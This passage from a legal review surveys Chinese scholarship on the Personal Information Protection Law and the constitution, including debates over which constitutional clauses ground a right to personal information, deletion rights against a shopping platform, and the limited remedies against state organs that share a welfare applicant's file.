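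Ding proposed remodelling private law on consumer law rather than abandoning it. He wanted people to have rights of access and correction in particular settings, public bodies to sue on behalf of many people, and risk to be regulated. The PIPL contains much of this. Wang Liming notes that procuratorates, consumer organisations specified by law and bodies chosen by the Cyberspace Administration can bring public-interest suits. The overlap between Ding's proposals and the PIPL may help explain why he wrote with Wang Liming in 2021 about applying the PIPL together with the Code.

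### A shopping platform refuses to delete

Suppose a woman closes her account with a shopping platform, withdraws her consent and asks it to delete her browsing history, delivery addresses and purchase records, but the platform refuses.

Article 1037 of the Civil Code would help her only if the platform had broken the law or its agreement with her. Shen shows how much further Article 47 of the PIPL goes. A handler must delete information, without waiting for a request, when:

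- it has achieved its purpose, cannot achieve it or no longer needs the information for it;
- it has stopped providing the product or service, or the storage period has ended;
- the person has withdrawn consent;
- its processing breaks the law or an agreement;
- another law or administrative regulation requires deletion.

The handler doesn't have to delete records that the law requires it to keep longer, or data that is technically difficult to delete, but it may only store and secure them. The E-Commerce Law makes platforms keep transaction records for at least three years, so the woman probably can't have the record of a recent purchase erased. She can insist that the platform stop using it to recommend products, and the platform should delete her browsing history unless it has another ground for keeping it.

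Wang Liming and Yang hold that she has the right to control the data. Once she shows that the data concern her and that she has withdrawn her consent, the platform must justify keeping them. Wang Cheng and Shen would also let her rely on a full right. Cheng would start from the platform's duty and ask her to show that it broke one. But Article 47 spells out that duty, so in either case she would point to her closed account and withdrawn consent. Zhou sees the refusal mainly as a breach of public law, which a regulator can act on without proof of harm. Wang Xixin would likewise see her request as a check on the platform and would favour a complaint to the regulator.

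All of them have to work with Article 50, which requires the platform to provide a convenient procedure for requests and lets her sue if it refuses hers. Mei reports that scholars still argue over whether such suits enforce a civil right or a public-law tool, and whether they will overwhelm the courts. Whichever theory is correct, the refusal is enough for the woman to bring a case. She can also complain to the authorities.

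If she wants money, she has to meet the conditions of Article 69. The platform must prove that it was not at fault, but she still has to show damage. That will be hard if her browsing history has merely stayed on a server. If a fraudster used her address and order details to cheat her, she has a loss, but she must still trace it to this platform rather than to a courier or another shop. The court can base the award on her loss or the platform's gain, and if both are hard to establish, it sets an amount according to the circumstances. Mei doubts that the platform's gain will be of much use as a measure, because a company's profit has many sources besides one person's data.

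The theories would lead to different results mainly where the text is open to interpretation. Suppose the platform says it has no technical means of removing her from a profile built on her purchases. Shen ranks the individual's personality interests above the handler's financial ones, which favours a narrow reading of the exception. Mei thinks Article 47 already has too few exceptions and points to Californian law, which lets companies keep data to detect security incidents or repair faults. A court that applied Wang and Peng's right to have information protected could find that the woman was adequately protected without deletion if the platform had encrypted the profile and stopped using it.

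## Objections from constitutional scholars, and the test of state power

Several constitutional scholars accept that data protection has a constitutional basis but question how Wang Xixin and Peng Chun, or scholars who make similar arguments, derive it. Some object to the choice of constitutional clause. Others think a theory centred on the state's duty to protect gives individuals too weak a claim against anyone, including the state.

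### One clause or a bundle

Wang and Peng place the whole right to personal information under Article 38, the dignity clause. Zhang Xiang, who cites them both and shares their premise, divides the right between two articles. He calls it a "bundle of fundamental rights", in which Article 40 protects information that arises from correspondence and Article 38 protects the rest. (Wang also writes of a bundle, but he means statutory rights such as access and deletion.) For Zhang, the right is a concept that scholars build from several clauses, and the constitution contains no single right of that name.

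The choice matters because the clauses limit the state to different degrees. Article 40 lists who may inspect correspondence and for what purposes, so a statute that let the tax office read people's messages would be unconstitutional however it was drafted. Article 38 has no such list, so if a statute let the tax office collect bank records, lawyers would have no agreed test for whether it went too far. Zhang warns against moving correspondence into a general right over personal information, because the state could then escape the stricter conditions of Article 40.

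Article 40, the stricter clause, has already made a difference. Mark Jia's *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), a study of why China's leadership adopted privacy laws, reports that an office of the national legislature declared local regulations unlawful for letting traffic police search drivers' phones. The office said the regulations violated citizens' "freedom and privacy of correspondence", the wording of Article 40. Traffic police belong to the public security organs, which may inspect correspondence for a criminal investigation, but a traffic stop seldom calls for one. Under Article 38 alone, the office would probably have had to weigh the driver's dignity against the usefulness of the evidence.

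Zhang would also consider adding equality to his bundle where an algorithm treats people differently, and perhaps property, each with its own standard of protection. But it will be hard to tell which clause applies. A messaging company, for example, holds the text of a conversation and also a profile inferred from thousands of conversations, mixed with shopping and location data. It is unclear how long such information keeps the protection of Article 40. Wang and Peng avoid this problem by relying on a single clause, but they give up the stricter test for correspondence.

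### What dignity covers

Zhang also gives the right a different aim, the free development of personality. His example is the "information cocoon", in which a recommendation system keeps showing people more of what they already like. The PIPL does not cover anonymous data, so a user has no claim under it against recommendations built on such data. Zhang argues that if the right protects the development of personality, the state may still have to regulate the system, and the user could even have a private-law claim under certain conditions. This extends the right well beyond the handling of personal information and makes it harder to say what the right excludes.

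Zhang derives free development from Article 38 by reading the clause much as German lawyers read their own. Liu Shuchen (2024), in *對《民法典》第990條第2款"一般人格權"的憲法解讀*, an article on the constitutional meaning of the Civil Code's general personality right, rejects this kind of borrowing. Liu thinks that "personal dignity" in Article 38 concerns people's outward characteristics and social standing, while the personal freedom in Article 37 protects the inner side of the person. Liu is not writing about data protection, but on this reading a false entry on a public blacklist would fall easily under Article 38, whereas secret tracking that never harmed anyone's reputation might need Article 37 as well. That would be a problem for Wang and Peng too, since they rely on Article 38 alone.

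Lu Zhenhao (2024) starts from Article 33, the human rights clause. In *作为人权的个人信息权益*, published in English as *Individuals' Information Rights and Interests as Human Rights*, Lu complains that scholars who look for a fundamental right have neglected this clause. The government's human rights action plan for 2021–2025 lists personal information rights and interests among civil and political rights, and Lu wants constitutional theory to take that classification seriously. To make the abstract clause more specific, Lu ties it to Article 38 and traces how dignity extends from the body to the home, then to correspondence and finally to personal information.

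The picture explains why data belongs in the series, but it doesn't supply a test. It could even weaken protection, because a government lawyer might argue that the outermost ring deserves the least. The action plan is also a policy statement, so it can show how officials classify the right but can't create a constitutional right.

In *论作为基本权利的个人信息受保护权*, Wu Fei (2025) defends a right with the same name as Wang and Peng's but finds a defect in every existing proof of it. Wu's own proof relies mainly on the dual nature of fundamental rights, as claims against the state and as principles for the whole legal system, with support from the constitution's preamble. The main argument may be circular, since a right has this dual nature only if it is already a fundamental right. The preamble may help with interpretation, but it is even less specific than Article 33.

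### Why companies owe public-law duties

Li Haiping criticizes the duty-to-protect theory's account of how a fundamental right reaches companies. According to the theory, the right binds the state, the state passes a statute, and the right thereby has an "indirect effect" on a company. Li thinks this confuses being bound by the right with being affected by it. The PIPL certainly affects platforms, but that doesn't explain why they should owe public-law duties, such as regular compliance audits, when ordinary private law could have governed their dealings with customers.

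Li also objects to describing the right as "objective law", a set of principles for the state to follow, because this neglects the individual who holds the right. *个人信息权的内涵、逻辑与体系建构*, an article on the structure of the right, offers a possible reply by treating the right to have personal information protected as both an individual right and objective law. Wang and Peng's argument does not require them to choose between the two.

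The question about companies is harder. Li (2025) has since proposed an answer in *基本权利保护义务关系结构的型变*, an article on the state's duty to protect in general that mentions neither Wang nor Peng. Li derives the duty from the words of the constitution instead of from the German idea of an objective value order. Li counts ten provisions that contain the language of protection in some form, and Article 38 is not one of them. On this reading, the state has a duty to protect dignity only when Article 38 is combined with Article 33, under which the state must "respect and protect" human rights. If Li is right, Wang and Peng's derivation is incomplete, though they could repair it by adding Article 33.

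Li then limits the duty to relations of "private power". A private party has this power if its resources, or its authority from a social organisation, let it impose its will on another party, who can refuse in theory but not in practice. Employers are a standard example. Li thinks the legislature should treat these relations differently from dealings between equals, with extra rights for the weaker side, extra duties for the stronger and a regulator to supervise them. The PIPL follows this pattern. Li blames the long dispute over the Civil Code and the PIPL on the legislature's failure to separate the two kinds of relation when it put rules meant for private power into a code for equals.

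This revision brings Li close to Wang, whose argument begins with the "data power" of platforms. Wang can reply that unequal power is the missing reason why a company owes public-law duties. But Li makes power a condition of the state's constitutional duty, and the PIPL has no such condition. Except for personal and household affairs, the law covers every handler, including a small clinic that keeps patients' phone numbers on a spreadsheet. Li allows the legislature some discretion to decide where private power exists, but that discretion would have to be broad to justify the PIPL's full reach.

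Whether the constitution binds a company directly also depends on the clause. Article 40 forbids any organisation or individual to infringe the freedom and secrecy of correspondence, so in Li's view it binds a phone company directly. Article 38 does so only if the company's power comes close to that of the state. Otherwise, a company's duties to respect dignity when handling data come from statute, and the legislature may choose those duties as long as it neither protects the individual too little nor restricts the company too much.

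### What the individual can demand

Zhu Zhen, who cites Wang but not Peng, objects that a right to "be protected" gives its holder nothing to claim from anyone in particular. Zhu takes part of the argument from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined Nowheresville, a place much like our world except that nobody has rights. People there may treat one another well, but no one can demand good treatment as something owed. Feinberg thought self-respect depends on being able to make such demands. Zhu concludes that a law meant to protect dignity needs rights that people can assert.

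Zhu adds that rights can produce new duties. Legislators can't foresee every use of data, but a judge can derive a new duty from an abstract right when a new practice appears. A statute that only lists duties gives the judge less basis for doing this. Yet Zhu concedes that protection without rights is sometimes stronger in practice, and that a data protection law should consist mainly of duties and prohibitions, with rights as a fallback.

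Wang and Peng can answer that under their right the state owes the individual a duty, and that the right is abstract enough to produce new duties. But a citizen can't claim what the state owes her in court, because Chinese courts don't enforce the constitution directly. Han Siyang (2023), in *个人信息保护中的主观公权利*, tries to solve this problem through administrative law by arguing for "subjective public rights", which are claims that an individual can enforce against the authorities. Where an agency deals with a person directly, Han thinks that constitutional clauses and parts of the PIPL can support such a claim. This would answer Zhu better than the duty to protect does, but it depends on judges accepting the theory.

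Zheng Xianjun is more concerned with what the state may do to people. She thinks current research in general has given up on defending people against the state, and she uses the ordinary doctrine of defensive rights to restore that defence. Under this doctrine, the state may limit the right only through law, the limits must be proportionate, and even the legislature may not touch a core defined by personal dignity.

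Wang and Peng also start from dignity, so they could accept all of this without accepting Zheng's further claim that people own their data. But the name of their right suggests help from the state more than resistance to it. If Cai Peiru's reading of EU law is a guide, they would have to rely mainly on dignity to keep the state out.

### State organs under the PIPL

Articles 33 to 37 of the PIPL deal with state organs. Article 33 applies the whole law to them. Under Article 34, they may process personal information for their statutory duties only within the powers and procedures set by laws and administrative regulations, and only as far as those duties require. Article 35 requires them to notify people of the processing, unless secrecy rules apply or notice would impede their work. Under Article 36, they must store the data in mainland China and carry out a security assessment before sending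 any abroad. Article 37 extends the rules to other bodies that the law authorises to manage public affairs.

On paper, Article 34 is close to what a defensive right requires. Zhang goes further and argues that a state organ without legal authority may not process personal information even if the person consents. Processing by the state is an exercise of public power, and a citizen's consent can't create public power.

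Zhang finds two weaknesses in the rules. First, Article 34 leaves the details to other laws, which contain few. The Resident Identity Card Law, for example, mostly requires officials to keep information confidential and has little on the risks at other stages of processing. Second, under Article 68, a state organ that breaks the law is ordered by its superior or the competent authority to correct the breach, and the officials responsible face discipline, whereas a company could face a heavy fine. Zhang concludes that, without better remedies, the right's defensive function will have no practical effect.

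Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law, anticipated much of this. In her analysis of the first draft, *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (DigiChina, 2021), she called the rules for state organs "largely aspirational" for the time being and urged the legislature to give citizens explicit legal tools against the state. The draft barred state organs from disclosing personal information or giving it to others, including other state organs, without consent or authorisation in law, but the final law dropped this rule. It still has a general rule requiring notice and consent for transfers between handlers, though an agency can argue that it needs no consent when it performs a statutory duty.

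Creemers (2022), in *China's emerging data protection framework*, concludes that the PIPL mainly regulates how large technology companies deal with consumers and does not meaningfully constrain the state's collection and use of data. Jia largely agrees about surveillance, where Chinese privacy law leaves "unreviewable exceptional zones". But he doesn't consider the law merely symbolic, because authorities enforce it and public interest suits against state organs have increased, though under official control.

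Jia argues that privacy law helps the central leadership present itself as the guardian of citizens against criminals, greedy firms and careless local governments, and never as a violator itself. This is awkward for any theory that stresses the state's role as protector, because the leadership can adopt the same language without limiting its own surveillance. Still, Wang and Peng's theory doesn't justify Article 68, and their right gives reasons to criticise the article if it is read as a full fundamental right. Zheng's charge is fair as a warning about emphasis, but the lack of remedies comes from the legislature's choices and the courts' limited role.

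### A welfare file reaches another office

Suppose a woman applies to her district's civil affairs office for income support. Her file contains her bank balance and a psychiatric diagnosis. An official sends a copy to the education bureau, where she has also applied to teach, and the bureau rejects her. No law or administrative regulation authorises the transfer.

On the constitutional reading, the office may not send the file and the bureau may not use it. The transfer affects her dignity because the bureau judges her by information she gave for another purpose. The state therefore needs a legal basis, and it has none, so no one needs to weigh her interests against the schools'. For Zhang, even her signed consent would make no difference. If the legislature later authorised such transfers, the question would be whether the new law went too far. Even then, if the file contained her private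 messages, the bureau could not obtain them because Article 40 protects them.

The officials might point to the rules on sharing government data. When Horsley wrote, these rules were policy rather than law. State Council measures of 2016 required a department that wanted another's records to state its need and intended use, and catalogued information by whether departments could share it. An administrative regulation on government data sharing has been in force since August 2025, and it gives agencies a stronger argument under Article 34. But a general power to share data doesn't show that a bureau needs a welfare applicant's diagnosis to choose teachers.

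The woman can enforce much less than the constitution forbids. She first has to find out about the transfer. Since 2008, rules on open government information have let people see and correct records about themselves, and challenge an unsatisfactory response in court. The PIPL adds a right to have records deleted, and Article 50 lets her sue if the bureau refuses. This is probably her strongest remedy. It could remove the file from the bureau's records, but it wouldn't get her the job.

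She can also complain to the authorities about the transfer. That may lead to an order and discipline under Article 68, but she controls neither. A lawsuit is less certain. In December 2020 the Supreme People's Court added disputes over privacy and personal information to its list of civil causes of action but not to its administrative list, so Horsley doubted that courts would enforce the law against agencies. A court might also treat the transfer as an internal matter between two offices. Han's theory would help her here, because under it individuals could bring claims based on the rules on state organs. She might do better to challenge the rejection, which plainly affects her, and argue that the bureau relied on a file it had no right to hold.

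Compensation is doubtful too. Horsley thought that people should be able to sue agencies for it, but the draft set out no procedure. She also noted that legal challenges to official action seldom succeed. If the office had sent out hundreds of files, a procuratorate could bring a public interest suit, which the woman could not start herself. Prosecutors could also charge an official who sold or illegally supplied the information, as they have done with police officers.

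Her position would be far worse if the file had gone to a state security bureau. Secrecy could override the duty to notify her, so she might never learn of the transfer. Courts are also reluctant to decide national security matters.
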